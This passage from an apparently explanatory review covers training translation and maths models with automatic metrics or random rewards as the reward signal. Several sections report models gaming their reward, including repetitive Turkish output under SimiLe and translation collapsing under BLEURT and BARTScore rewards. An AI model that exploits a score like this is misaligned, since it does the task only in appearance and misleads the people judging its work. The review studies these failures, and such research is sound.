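$$\mathrm{LP} = e^{\,1 - \max(|r|, |h|)/\min(|r|, |h|)}, \qquad \mathrm{SimiLe} = \mathrm{LP}^{\alpha} \cdot \mathrm{SIM}.$$

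Weakening the penalty improved results slightly, so they set $\alpha$ to 0.25. The table shows the share of the similarity score that an output keeps after the penalty.

| Output length | Share kept with $\alpha = 1$ | Share kept with $\alpha = 0.25$ |
|---|---|---|
| Half the reference | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Same as the reference | 1 | 1 |
| 10% too long | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 50% too long | 0.61 | 0.88 |
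| Twice the reference | 0.37 | 0.78 |

An output 50% too long has a length penalty of $e^{-0.5}$, or 0.61, which the exponent weakens to 0.88. A perfect translation written twice would still score 0.78, about the average similarity of the best German system on its test set. The penalty also does not lower the score for repetition within a sentence of the right length.

*Using Semantic Similarity as Reward for Reinforcement Learning in Sentence Generation* (Yasui, Tsuruoka and Nagata, 2019), presented at the same conference, describes a different length problem. The reward came from a BERT network trained to predict human similarity ratings. BERT has no end-of-sentence token, so the program deleted the translator's end-of-sentence token before scoring. The translator therefore got no feedback on whether it had ended its sentence, and some of its translations did not end properly.

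### Ten epochs on the score

The second phase follows the recipe of Edunov and colleagues, whose code Wieting and colleagues adapted. They first trained each model with cross-entropy for 200 epochs, using label smoothing. They then trained it for 10 epochs on

$$L = \gamma L_{\text{CE}} + (1 - \gamma) L_{\text{risk}},$$

where $L_{\text{risk}}$ is the expected cost from minimum risk training and the cost of a candidate is one minus its SimiLe score. Both phases ended with a few more epochs at a rapidly falling learning rate. For each source sentence, beam search supplied eight candidates, and the reference was not among them.

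Wieting and colleagues chose $\gamma$ from 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, so cross-entropy kept a substantial weight. They expected it to supply some of the fluency that SIM does not measure. Edunov and colleagues had already found that mixing in cross-entropy helped even when BLEU was the reward. On German–English talks, the mixture scored 32.85 BLEU, compared with 32.45 for minimum risk training alone.

The models were small convolutional networks trained on only about 210,000 to 280,000 sentence pairs per language. For comparison, Wieting and colleagues trained other models the same way, but with smoothed BLEU or an equal mixture of BLEU and SimiLe as the reward.

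### BLEU rose more when the reward was not BLEU

Each cell in the table gives BLEU and then average SIM on the test set, both on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Source language | Cross-entropy | BLEU reward | SimiLe reward | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 27.52 / 76.19 | 27.92 / 76.28 | 28.56 / 77.52 | 28.25 / 76.92 |
| Czech | 17.02 / 67.55 | 17.38 / 67.87 | 17.60 / 68.89 | 17.52 / 68.26 |
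| Russian | 17.92 / 69.13 | 17.97 / 69.29 | 18.44 / 70.69 | 18.26 / 70.32 |
| Turkish | 14.47 / 65.97 | 15.10 / 66.53 | 15.47 / 67.76 | 15.40 / 67.14 |

Training on SimiLe produced the highest BLEU in every language, with statistically significant leads over both cross-entropy training and training on BLEU itself. The significance test accounts only for variation in the choice of test sentences, but differences between training runs are probably too small to explain the gains over cross-entropy. Edunov and colleagues found a standard deviation of about 0.08 BLEU across five runs of a similar model.

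These figures come from a September 2019 revision. In the July conference version, Wieting and colleagues reported much larger gains in similarity, with German rising from 74.96 to 87.32. The revision reduced the German gain from more than 12 points to 1.3 and changed the BLEU scores much less.

Training with SimiLe as the reward raised BLEU by an average of 0.79 over cross-entropy, compared with 0.36 when BLEU was the reward. Even the SimiLe gain is about the size of Google's English–French gain, which raters did not notice.

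Yasui and colleagues got a different result. On four German–English test sets, their similarity reward raised BLEU above the level of cross-entropy training, but a GLEU reward raised it further on every set, by between 0.03 and 1.82 points. The similarity reward produced the highest estimated similarity. They used REINFORCE with almost no cross-entropy in the second phase, and a different embedding network, so several things could explain the disagreement, and SimiLe's lead on BLEU may depend on other parts of its training setup.

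### Evidence on why SimiLe trained faster

Wieting and colleagues also found that models learned faster from SimiLe. After one epoch of the second phase, the German model reached 28.10 BLEU with the SimiLe reward and 27.63 with the BLEU reward. The expected cost on validation data also fell faster with the SimiLe reward, whether they measured it with SimiLe or BLEU.

To test their explanation, they compared the scores of the eight candidates for each German validation sentence before the second phase began. Each set of eight candidates makes 28 pairs, for a total of 86,268 pairs. The two scores in a pair differed 99.0% of the time under SimiLe and 85.1% under BLEU. The average difference was 4.8 points for SimiLe and 4.3 for BLEU.

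Ties were therefore much more common under BLEU, but they affected only about 15% of pairs, and the average differences were similar. Smoothing had presumably removed many of the ties that unsmoothed BLEU would give. The model can still learn from a set of eight candidates when a few of them tie, so ties alone seem too rare to explain why the BLEU reward produced less than half the gain. BLEU's lack of partial credit may matter more, since a difference in BLEU doesn't help if it favours the wrong candidate.

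Another experiment by Wieting and colleagues supports this reading. Larger sets of candidates helped the SimiLe reward more than the BLEU reward. They had expected the opposite, because a larger set should contain more distinct scores. They suggested that SimiLe is the better measure once there are enough candidates to choose from.

A large vocabulary may also limit the gains from training on BLEU. Yehudai, Choshen and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Large Action Spaces for Neural Machine Translation*, adapted the SimiLe code and used the same four languages, with BLEU as the reward. Their gains were again small, between 0.17 and 0.60 points. They argued that a model choosing among tens of thousands of tokens can try too few of them to learn much from a reward.

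With the English vocabulary cut to 1,000 tokens, the gains rose to between 0.83 and 1.59 points. But these models started from lower scores, which usually leaves more room for improvement. Even after the second phase, they scored below the large-vocabulary models trained only with cross-entropy.

In a second experiment, Yehudai and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the output layer fixed word embeddings from BERT, so that what the model learns about one word carries over to related words. This raised the starting scores, and the average gain from BLEU training still grew from 0.22 to 0.65 points. A model can therefore improve more from BLEU training with the same reward if it has another way to learn that "doctor" and "physician" are related.

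A model can learn quickly from an embedding-based reward and then lose the gains. In *BERTTune*, Jauregi Unanue, Parnell and Piccardi (2021) fine-tuned translation models on BERTScore. They fed BERT a weighted average of word embeddings at each position instead of sampling whole sentences, which gives the score a gradient. On German–English validation data, BERTScore peaked in the second epoch and was back at its starting level in the fourth, and BLEU fell while BERTScore was rising. On the test set, however, the best version improved both scores, raising BLEU from 33.61 to 33.97.

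Jauregi Unanue and colleagues attributed the decline to overfitting and recommended stopping training after a few epochs. They did not collect human ratings. Researchers have since used embedding rewards with large language models, as in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026).

### Names, numbers and word order

One German validation sentence shows how BLEU can give the worse translation a higher score. The reference translation is "Workers have begun to clean up in Röszke" (Röszke is a village in Hungary).

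| Translation | Reward in training | SIM | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Workers are beginning to clean up workers." | BLEU | 69.1 | 29.2 |
| "In Röszke, workers are beginning to clean up." | SimiLe | 95.4 | 26.0 |

The first translation leaves out the place and says the workers are cleaning up workers. Both translations share the phrase "to clean up" with the reference, but the second is longer, so a smaller share of its words match, which lowers its BLEU score. BLEU also doesn't count "are beginning" as a match for "have begun". The change in word order doesn't affect SIM, which is much higher for the translation that names Röszke.

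In another example, the reference is "All that stuff sure does take a toll". The model trained on BLEU wrote "None of this takes a toll", which reverses the meaning, and BLEU scored it above the correct "All of this is certain to take its toll". Wieting and colleagues found both examples by searching for sentences on which the two metrics disagreed most, so the examples don't show how often this happens.

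Wieting and colleagues used an F1 score to measure how accurately each system produced different kinds of words across the test sets. Compared with the BLEU reward, SimiLe raised the score by an average of 1.5 points for numbers and about 0.6 for nouns and names, but only 0.1 for verbs and hardly at all for words such as "the". Words that carry a lot of meaning tend to have larger embeddings, which count for more when the embeddings are averaged, so training rewards the model more for getting those words right.

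This emphasis can also cause translation errors. For the reference "Prof. Dr. Caglar continued:", the SimiLe system produced "There are no Dr. Caglar." It was the only system to include the name, but its translation received the lowest possible rating.

### What the translators thought

For each language, translators rated each system's output for 200 test sentences from 0 to 5 based on how well it conveyed the information in the reference.

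| Source language | Cross-entropy | BLEU reward | SimiLe reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.93 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Czech | 0.98 | 0.90 | 1.02 |
| Russian | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.31 |
| Turkish | 0.98 | 1.03 | 0.78 |

All of these ratings are low. On this scale, a 1 means the topic is the same but the meaning is different, and a 2 means some key information is different. The systems compared usually got the meaning wrong, so the result may not apply to better systems.

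Training on BLEU raised BLEU in all four languages but lowered the rating in three of them. The drops were small, at 0.08 in German and Czech and 0.01 in Russian, and Wieting and colleagues did not mark any as significant. As with Google's system, there is no evidence in the ratings that a higher BLEU score meant better translations.

SimiLe had the highest rating in German, Czech and Russian. Its lead over the BLEU reward was significant in German and Russian and fell just short in Czech (p = 0.06). Its lead over cross-entropy was significant only in Russian. Averaged over the four languages, SimiLe and cross-entropy were both rated 1.03, and the BLEU reward 1.00. The abstract's claim that SimiLe produces better translations therefore holds mainly against BLEU training, which may have been worse than no second phase.

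Two details add uncertainty to the human ratings. The translators saw only sentences of 3 to 25 tokens that the SimiLe and BLEU systems translated differently, so the gap between those two systems would be smaller over all sentences. The translators also probably judged the earlier systems, because the ratings are the same in the July and September versions of the paper, while the BLEU scores of nearly all the retrained systems changed.

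Individual ratings were noisy as well. In one published example, the cross-entropy and SimiLe systems both wrote "In the 21st century, the 21st century is servants," but one copy received a 0 and the other a 1. Errors like this should mostly average out over 200 sentences, but they are large compared with differences of less than 0.1.

### Repetition in Turkish

For Turkish, the SimiLe system was rated 0.78, significantly below the systems trained with cross-entropy (0.98) and the BLEU reward (1.03). Wieting and colleagues examined the translations and found that SimiLe's were often repetitive, which was much less of a problem with the other two systems.

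The automatic scores did not reflect this. SIM rose by 1.79 points in Turkish, more than in any other language, and BLEU rose by a full point. If the translators did judge the earlier systems, the scores and ratings do not cover exactly the same systems, but SimiLe also led on both metrics in Turkish in the July version. This looks like gaming of the score, and it is the same fault the length penalty was meant to prevent.

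The sentence about the 21st century shows that repetition can incur little length penalty. Its reference is "We are talking about the 21st century: servants." The output repeats "the 21st century" but is only about 10% longer than the reference, so it keeps roughly 98% of its similarity score. The cross-entropy system wrote the same sentence, so SimiLe training did not create the repetition, but it did not remove it either. The system trained on BLEU translated the sentence correctly. Unlike SIM, BLEU has a clipping rule that gives no credit for the second copy of a phrase.

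Wieting and colleagues suggested that SimiLe needs a model that already translates reasonably well. Turkish had the lowest BLEU score after cross-entropy training, at 14.47. They also said that SimiLe improved most over the BLEU reward in German and Russian, which had the highest starting scores. This is true of the BLEU scores, but in the human ratings Czech improved more than Russian (0.12 compared with 0.10).

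A weak starting model could cause the problem, since more of its candidates would contain repetition and fewer would be free of it. But four languages are too few to establish a threshold, and the Turkish training data also came from a different news corpus. A direct test would compare weaker and stronger starting models for the same language. Training on an equal mixture of BLEU and SimiLe might also have reduced the repetition, as adding CIDEr to SPICE did for captions, but the translators did not rate output from models trained that way.

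## Constant-reward tests: does the score cause the gain?

When BLEU rises during score-based training, the gain may come from the score, but it may also come from the thousands of extra updates on the model's own outputs, or from researchers usually keeping whichever version does best on validation data. Researchers can test this by repeating the training with a reward that carries no information about quality, such as 1 for every output. Any gain that remains must have a cause other than the score.

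In 2019, Choshen and colleagues trained a translation model with a constant reward, and BLEU rose almost exactly as much as with a real reward. In 2021, Kiegeland and Kreutzer found a setting in which a constant reward did not improve BLEU, while BLEU rewards raised it by several points.

### The peakiness effect

Policy gradient training learns only from the model's own samples, and a pretrained model seldom samples more than a few likely tokens at each position. If rewards are never negative, as with BLEU, each update makes the sampled tokens more probable. Choshen and colleagues concluded that already likely tokens should become more probable at first, even when a less likely token is better. They call this the peakiness effect, where peakiness is the share of probability on the most likely tokens.

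The effect does not depend on what the score measures. If every output of the earlier four-output model earns a reward of 1, sampling A raises A's logit by 0.30, and sampling anything else lowers it by 0.70. The model samples A 70% of the time, so most updates raise A's logit even though the average change is zero, as it must be for a constant reward. D's logit rises by 0.99 when the model samples D and falls by 0.01 otherwise. In about 60% of runs of 50 samples, D never appears, so its logit only falls. A short training run may miss the rare, large updates that would balance the frequent, small ones.

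Choshen and colleagues checked this on 10,000 sets of token probabilities from a trained translation model. After one REINFORCE step with a constant reward, the ten most likely tokens gained probability far more often than they lost it. Average entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are, fell from 2.9 to 2.85.

### How long a better token takes to win

Choshen and colleagues then simulated a single position in a translation to see whether a better token would eventually become more probable than the initial top tokens. The model was one softmax over 30,715 tokens, with starting probabilities from a real translation model. One token, the target, earned a reward of 2. Any other token among the ten most probable earned 1, and the rest earned 0.

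The target became the most probable token within 100,000 steps only if it started in second place. Targets that started below fourth place made hardly any visible progress even after a million steps. Choshen and colleagues estimate that real training spends roughly that many steps on positions where the model's first choice is wrong. Entropy fell from 3 to about 0.001 within 100,000 steps, so the model became almost certain of one token.

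The simulation made learning easier by using a noise-free reward and a learning rate of 0.1, about a thousand times the usual rate in translation. But it left out the parameter sharing between positions that can help a real network apply what it learns in one sentence to similar ones. It also used no negative rewards, although Choshen and colleagues mention that their simulations converged faster with rewards centred on zero.

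### Translation with a constant reward

For the full-scale test, Choshen and colleagues trained a German–English Transformer with cross-entropy on the WMT15 data, then continued with REINFORCE on sentences from the same data. They rewarded each sampled token with the average BLEU score of several completions of the sentence.

| Training | Test BLEU |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 30.31 |
| Then REINFORCE with a BLEU reward | 30.73 |
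| Then REINFORCE with a constant reward of 1 | 30.72 |

Several other reward functions gave scores between 30.73 and 30.84. With the BLEU reward, the average entropy of the model's predictions fell from 3.45 to 2.82, as expected from the peakiness effect. The model ranked the reference token first at more positions and second at fewer, but the lower ranks in the top ten showed little consistent change. Training therefore could not correct many of the errors. The model already ranked the reference token first about two-thirds of the time, but in about half of the remaining cases it ranked that token fourth or lower.

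Subtracting a constant baseline, so that the expected reward was zero, stopped the model from learning. A baseline normally speeds up REINFORCE, so Choshen and colleagues took this as another sign that the gain came from reinforcing every sample rather than from the differences in reward.

It is less clear why greater peakiness would raise BLEU. Choshen and colleagues cite earlier work in which sharpening a language model's probabilities improved its output about as much as a more elaborate training method. Sharpening every position by the same factor can't change a greedy translation, because the most probable token stays the same, but it can change the result of beam search, which compares products of probabilities. Training on samples also sharpens some positions more than others.

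The constant-reward run also depended partly on BLEU, because Choshen and colleagues stopped training when BLEU on a development set no longer improved. If the extra updates changed the model at random, this stopping rule would favour changes that happened to raise BLEU. That could account for part of a gain as small as 0.4 points, though Choshen and colleagues found the gain very stable across trials and pretrained models.

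### Why minimum risk training misses the maximum

Minimum risk training rescales the probabilities of the sampled candidates so that they sum to one. Choshen and colleagues prove with a small counterexample that this changes the goal of training. Their model has one parameter $\theta$ between 0 and 0.5 and three possible outputs.

| Output | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| a | $\theta$ | 1 |
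| b | $2\theta^2$ | 0 |
| c | $1 - \theta - 2\theta^2$ | 0.5 |

The expected reward is

$$R(\theta) = \theta + 0.5\,(1 - \theta - 2\theta^2) = 0.5 + 0.5\,\theta - \theta^2,$$

which is highest at $\theta = 0.25$. Minimum risk training with two samples per update and no smoothing ($\alpha = 1$) instead settles at about 0.295.

The error comes from the rescaling. If the two samples are a and c, a higher $\theta$ shifts weight from c to a, which raises the average reward within the pair. It also makes the worthless output b more probable, but the calculation ignores this because b is not in the pair. Pairs that contain b push $\theta$ down, but not enough to offset the upward push from a and c.

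In this example the mistake lowers the expected reward only slightly, from 0.5625 at the right value of $\theta$ to 0.5605 at the wrong one. Choshen and colleagues point out that writing the model in terms of a different parameter could put the two solutions arbitrarily far apart. That would not change the loss in reward. The proof therefore removes a theoretical guarantee, but it doesn't show that the bias does much harm in practice.

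In the one-position simulation, minimum risk training had much the same limits as REINFORCE. It succeeded when the target token was initially the second most probable and struggled when the target ranked third or lower. The peakiness effect was small, probably because tokens outside the sampled set don't lose probability to those inside it.

### A test on a new domain

Kiegeland and Kreutzer suspected that Choshen and colleagues had used a weak form of policy gradient training on a case with little left to learn. They ran the comparison in two settings. In the first, the model trained with rewards on the TED talk subtitles it already knew from cross-entropy training. In the second, the adaptation described earlier, a model trained on WMT15 data learned to translate the subtitles from rewards, without seeing any reference translations. The table shows the beam search results for the second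 setting. The third column gives each method's improvement as a share of the improvement from supervised fine-tuning, which is ordinary cross-entropy training on the subtitles' reference translations.

| Training on the new domain | BLEU | Share of supervised gain | Rise in the top token's probability | Change in the reference token's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.35 | | | |
| Constant reward | 20.35 | 0% | 115% | −0.123 |
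| Policy gradient | 22.62 | 25% | 89% | +0.095 |
| Policy gradient with average baseline | 24.53 | 46% | 95% | +0.103 |
| Minimum risk training | 27.08 | 75% | 104% | +0.126 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 29.38 | 100% | 25% | not reported |

The constant reward made the model peakier than any other method did, but BLEU fell during training, so the 20.35 in the table appears to be the score of the unchanged starting model. A learning rate ten times lower prevented the fall but gained only 0.09 points. Kiegeland and Kreutzer also trained the model on its own translations of the subtitles, as if they were correct. This gained at most 0.1 points, so exposure to new source sentences can't explain the improvement either.

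The model became more certain with both a constant reward and a BLEU reward, as measured by the top token's probability. But the reference token's probability fell with the constant reward and rose with the BLEU reward.

Varying the sampling temperature gives weaker evidence against the peakiness explanation. On the familiar subtitles, a temperature of 0.8 raised the top token's probability by 30% and a temperature of 1.2 raised it by only 17%, but the BLEU scores were almost the same, at 34.26 and 34.15. On the new domain, the lower temperature produced both more peakiness and a higher BLEU score. Kiegeland and Kreutzer attribute the higher score to reduced exploration. The constant-reward run can separate that effect from a benefit of peakiness, which the temperature results can't do.

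They also counted how often the reference token held each rank before and after training on the familiar subtitles. Raising the temperature or adding a baseline moved more reference tokens out of the lowest ranks. Low-ranked tokens can therefore rise, although the simulation had suggested this was nearly impossible.

### What remained to be learned

The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. When training continued on data from the same source as before, Choshen and colleagues gained 0.4 points, and Kiegeland and Kreutzer's best methods gained about 0.5. The large gains came when the model had a new domain to learn. *RL in NMT*, a Heidelberg University blog post on reinforcement learning for translation, had already noted that gains in earlier work were large when the starting model had not trained on the test domain or when researchers combined rewards with cross-entropy,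 and smaller when the starting model was well tuned.

Using a baseline and rescaling the rewards both improved results on the new domain, which shows that updates that push away from bad samples also helped. Rescaling raised BLEU without increasing peakiness. But plain policy gradient training gained 2.27 points on the same domain without any negative rewards, so the room for improvement seems to matter more than the sign of the updates.

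Two differences between the studies remain unexplained. With a constant reward on familiar data, Choshen and colleagues gained 0.41 BLEU points, while Kiegeland and Kreutzer gained 0.01. Kiegeland and Kreutzer's model barely changed in that run, with the top token's probability up by only 1%, so the run is weak evidence about whether peakiness can raise BLEU. The second difference is that a baseline stopped learning in one study but improved it in the other. The studies used different networks, learning rates and ways of assigning rewards.

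Both sets of results suggest that a short second phase of training on familiar data mostly re-ranks outputs that pretraining had already made likely. Kiegeland and Kreutzer's results fit this well, since minimum risk training raised greedy decoding from 33.49 to 34.52 BLEU but beam search only from 34.12 to 34.68. Much of the benefit came from the model ranking first the outputs that a wider search would otherwise have found. Choshen and colleagues suggest that re-ranking a list of candidate translations might achieve the same thing more easily.

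Even on the new domain, the model could only reinforce translations it had sampled itself, yet it recovered three-quarters of the supervised gain. This suggests that a pretrained model can produce many good translations that it doesn't rank first. But when references are available, as they are in most of the experiments described so far, ordinary fine-tuning on them works better for a new domain. Kiegeland and Kreutzer think rewards are mainly useful when people can rate translations but nobody has written references.

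### Random rewards in mathematics

In 2025 the same question came up for large language models. Developers often train them on mathematics problems with GRPO, giving a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The training method is the same, but the reward is not a similarity score. A constant reward is useless as a control here, because a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers with equal rewards. A random reward avoids this problem.

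Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with several kinds of reward. They tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, where it scored 49.4% before this training.

| Reward | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | 29.1 |
| Match with the model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Match with a wrong answer | 24.1 |
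| Coin flip | 21.4 |
| Answer appears in a box | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin flip produced almost three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards. In other model families, the result did not hold, and Llama and OLMo models usually stayed flat or got worse with such rewards. The gains were also much smaller on AIME 2025, a competition whose problems were written after the models' training data ended. Rewards other than the correct-answer reward changed accuracy there by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

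GRPO gives outputs with below-average rewards a negative advantage. If most randomly rewarded answers are correct, most penalised ones are too, and the two effects cancel on average. A high share of correct answers therefore doesn't explain why random rewards work.

Shao and colleagues traced the remaining signal to GRPO's clipping. Let $\rho$ be a token's current probability divided by its probability at sampling time, and let $\mu$ be the average size of the positive part of the advantage. With random rewards, the expected update is

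$$\mu \cdot \begin{cases} +\nabla \rho & \text{if } \rho < 1 - \varepsilon \\ 0 & \text{if } 1 - \varepsilon \le \rho \le 1 + \varepsilon \\ -\nabla \rho & \text{if } \rho > 1 + \varepsilon. \end{cases}$$

Clipping removes the rewards for going further above the band and the penalties for going further below it. The remaining updates pull the token's probability back towards the band. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token that starts at a probability of 0.85 would have to exceed 1.02 before this pull could lower it, which is impossible. A token that starts at 0.02 only has to exceed 0.024. Likely tokens can therefore gain probability without being pulled back down, while unlikely tokens can be pulled down after a small increase. The result resembles the peakiness effect, though it has a different cause.

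Making likely behaviour more common helps only if that behaviour is good. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code, which it could not run, in 65% of its answers. Answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time, and those without it 28.0%. Training with coin-flip rewards raised the share with code to about 95%. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, this shift would have added about 10 points, or roughly half the gain. One version of OLMo wrote code in 98% of its answers but was more accurate without it, so writing code more often would not have helped.

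Prompting had a similar effect without any training. Making Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points. In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the same group reported that an irrelevant prompt raised it by 19.4 points. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared starting scores in several such papers with official or standardised results and found discrepancies. They argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model given a better prompt.

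### Memory, clipping or model strength

Wu, Zhang and colleagues proposed in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) that the model had seen the test problems before. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model of similar size. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, neither model completed any problem this way. If so, random rewards might help the model retrieve answers it had memorised.

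They also trained the model on newly generated arithmetic problems, which it could not have memorised. Correct rewards improved its results steadily, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewards for wrong answers quickly ruined its performance. This is strong evidence that random rewards don't teach arithmetic, but weaker evidence that memory explains the MATH-500 gains, because long calculations with decimals differ from competition problems in other ways too.

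*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) gives evidence that memory contributes to the gain. It compares the original model with a version trained on uninformative rewards, using problems that the original got wrong and the trained version got right. The trained version was also better at completing these problems when they were truncated on MATH-500, but not on LiveMathBench. A small improvement on LiveMathBench came from the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, which suggests changes such as a more standard solution layout.

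In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) reject clipping as the cause. In their runs, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and its contribution to the update was at least 17 times smaller than the unclipped part. But with random rewards, the unclipped part averages out over many samples, so a much smaller push in a consistent direction could still outweigh it.

Their experiments are more convincing. Accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Shao and colleagues had found no robust gain without clipping, but their unclipped runs varied widely, and some improved by chance. Chen and colleagues found that clipping lowers entropy, though lower entropy did not always lead to higher accuracy. When trained on harder problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B drifted without improving.

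Chen and colleagues argue instead that strong models benefit from random rewards because most of their samples are already correct. If $n$ of $G$ samples are correct, they calculate that random rewards lower the correct samples' total reward, relative to the group mean, by an average of $n(G - n)/G$. For 16 samples, this is 4 when half are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. But random rewards give correct samples no advantage on average, so this loss is the advantage that proper rewards would have given them. It therefore explains why strong models lose less, but not why they improve.

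In support of their view, a stronger Llama model trained on the outputs of a reasoning model also gained on MATH-500. A smaller Qwen model that may have seen the test problems did not gain as much. Memorization alone therefore doesn't seem to explain the gains, but it could still contribute, because Chen and colleagues say the models used to build the stronger Llama also show signs of having seen MATH-500.

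*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. In the revised abstract of *Spurious Rewards*, from February 2026, Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, but add that such gains do not reflect "genuine capability improvements".

A random-reward control is useful even though the cause of its gain is disputed, because it includes the effects of clipping, prompt format and memorised answers as well as the extra training. It must use the same model and test as the main experiment, since a control on Llama would have missed nearly all of Qwen's gain. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, correct rewards added only 7.7 points more than random ones. A new reward that raises this model's score by 20 points has done no better than random rewards.

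## Training on learned metrics until translation collapses: BLEURT and BARTScore, 2023

Learned metrics seemed a better reward than BLEU because they predict human ratings. In 2021, researchers at the South Korean company Naver trained translation models on BLEURT and saw modest signs of improvement. In 2023, Yan and colleagues trained on BLEURT in more language directions, and one of their models began translating unrelated sentences as the same hotel review.

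### BLEURT as a reward, 2021

In *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021) hoped BLEURT would pass on human preferences and give a smoother training signal. Like SimiLe, BLEURT can rank candidates that tie under BLEU.

They started from models trained with cross-entropy to translate German, Romanian, Russian and Japanese into English. Minimum risk training needs the model's probability for every candidate, which takes a lot of memory when the reward is also a large network. An existing alternative compares only the highest-scoring candidate and the most probable of the others. This was unstable with BLEURT, because it lowers the probable candidate even when its score is good, and a worse one may take its place. Shu and colleagues instead compared the best candidate $y^+$ with the worst candidate $y^-$ out of ten from beam search:

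$$L = \max\left(0,\; \alpha\left(r(y^+) - r(y^-)\right) - s(y^+) + s(y^-)\right).$$

Here $r$ is the reward and $s$ is the translation model's score for a candidate. The loss reaches zero once the model scores the best candidate far enough above the worst, and the required gap grows with the difference in reward.

Training usually converged within two epochs. The reward on validation data rose steadily for BLEURT but less steadily for smoothed BLEU. Shu and colleagues attributed this difference to ties. Each cell in the table gives BLEU and then BLEURT on test data.

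| Source language | Cross-entropy | Smoothed BLEU reward | BLEURT reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 30.21 / 0.167 | 30.98 / 0.164 | 28.94 / 0.195 |
| Romanian | 34.11 / 0.069 | 34.47 / 0.071 | 34.17 / 0.077 |
| Russian | 34.20 / 0.086 | 35.11 / 0.094 | 33.07 / 0.155 |
| Japanese | 28.81 / 0.154 | 28.92 / 0.174 | 20.75 / 0.202 |

Shu and colleagues report the BLEURT gains as relative increases of 11% to 80%. These percentages make the gains look larger than they are, because this version of BLEURT has no fixed range and average scores are close to zero. Scores for individual translations had a standard deviation of 0.48, so even the largest average gain, 0.069 for Russian, is about a seventh of a standard deviation. BLEU fell in three of the four languages, including by 8 points for Japanese.

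Crowd workers then compared pairs of translations with the reference, using 50 sentences for each of German, Russian and Japanese. They judged adequacy (closeness in meaning), fluency and coverage (how much of the content the translation keeps). The table shows how often the majority preferred each model; the rest were ties.

| Comparison | Adequacy | Fluency | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEURT reward against cross-entropy | 24% to 22% | 21% to 21% | 23% to 17% |
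| BLEU reward against cross-entropy | 26% to 16% | 21% to 17% | 22% to 16% |
| BLEURT reward against BLEU reward | 27% to 23% | 23% to 23% | 25% to 22% |

The coverage result is too weak to support Shu and colleagues' conclusion that BLEURT training clearly improves coverage. The difference between 23% and 17% is about nine sentences, and chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly 30% of the time. The BLEU reward also did at least as well as BLEURT on all three criteria when each was compared with cross-entropy. The Japanese votes are more informative. They were close to even although BLEU had fallen by 8 points, so a large drop in BLEU doesn't always mean people will find the translations worse.

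Shu and colleagues also examined 40 translations for which BLEURT had risen sharply and BLEU had fallen. They judged 25 to be better than before, 10 about the same and 5 worse. By their judgment, therefore, BLEURT was usually right when the two metrics disagreed this strongly.

Shu and colleagues noticed that BLEURT had a weakness with rare words. In an example they constructed, two translations of a sentence about the basketball player Zach LaVine differed only in the surname but received very different BLEURT scores. They called this a potential risk, but concluded that their models were "not simply hacking the metric model with unrealistic translations".

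### Training on one metric at a time

Yan and colleagues trained models to translate English to and from German, Chinese and Finnish. After full cross-entropy training, they switched to minimum risk training with 12 candidates from beam search, using a different metric as the reward in each run. In the main experiments, they used no cross-entropy in this second phase.

BARTScore measures the probability that BART, a pretrained text generator, assigns to one text given another. For translation into English, Yan and colleagues used the probability of the output given the reference and of the reference given the output. For translation out of English, they used the probability of the output given the source. UniTE, like COMET, is trained to predict human ratings. One version takes the output and the reference as input, and another also takes the source.

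From each run, Yan and colleagues kept the model that scored highest on the metric it was trained on. The table gives these models' BLEU on test data, calculated from the percentage changes in their paper.

| Reward | English–German | German–English | English–Chinese | Chinese–English | English–Finnish | Finnish–English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (cross-entropy only) | 28.4 | 31.4 | 37.2 | 45.4 | 28.7 | 38.1 |
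| BLEU | 28.4 | 31.7 | 37.2 | 45.6 | 28.9 | 38.3 |
| BERTScore | 28.6 | 31.4 | 37.3 | 45.6 | 28.5 | 37.4 |
| COMET | 24.2 | 29.8 | 35.0 | 42.2 | 25.2 | 37.1 |
| UniTE, reference only | 19.4 | 26.2 | 33.3 | 39.9 | 24.5 | 34.1 |
| UniTE, source and reference | 17.3 | 28.4 | 32.5 | 41.4 | 23.1 | 35.7 |
| BLEURT | 0.0 | 31.0 | 1.2 | 42.2 | 14.0 | 36.7 |
| BARTScore | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 35.1 |

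Training on BLEU or BERTScore changed little. BERTScore rose by less than 1% in every translation direction. Yan and colleagues think BLEU had little room to improve because they had already used it to choose the best cross-entropy model.

Training on COMET lowered BLEU by 1.0 to 4.2 points, and training on UniTE lowered it by 2.4 to 11.1. Yan and colleagues suggest that these models may have shifted towards different words with the same meaning. That would fit the Japanese result from 2021, but nobody rated these translations. The explanation is also doubtful for UniTE on English–German, where BERTScore, which gives credit for paraphrases, fell by 12% to 15%.

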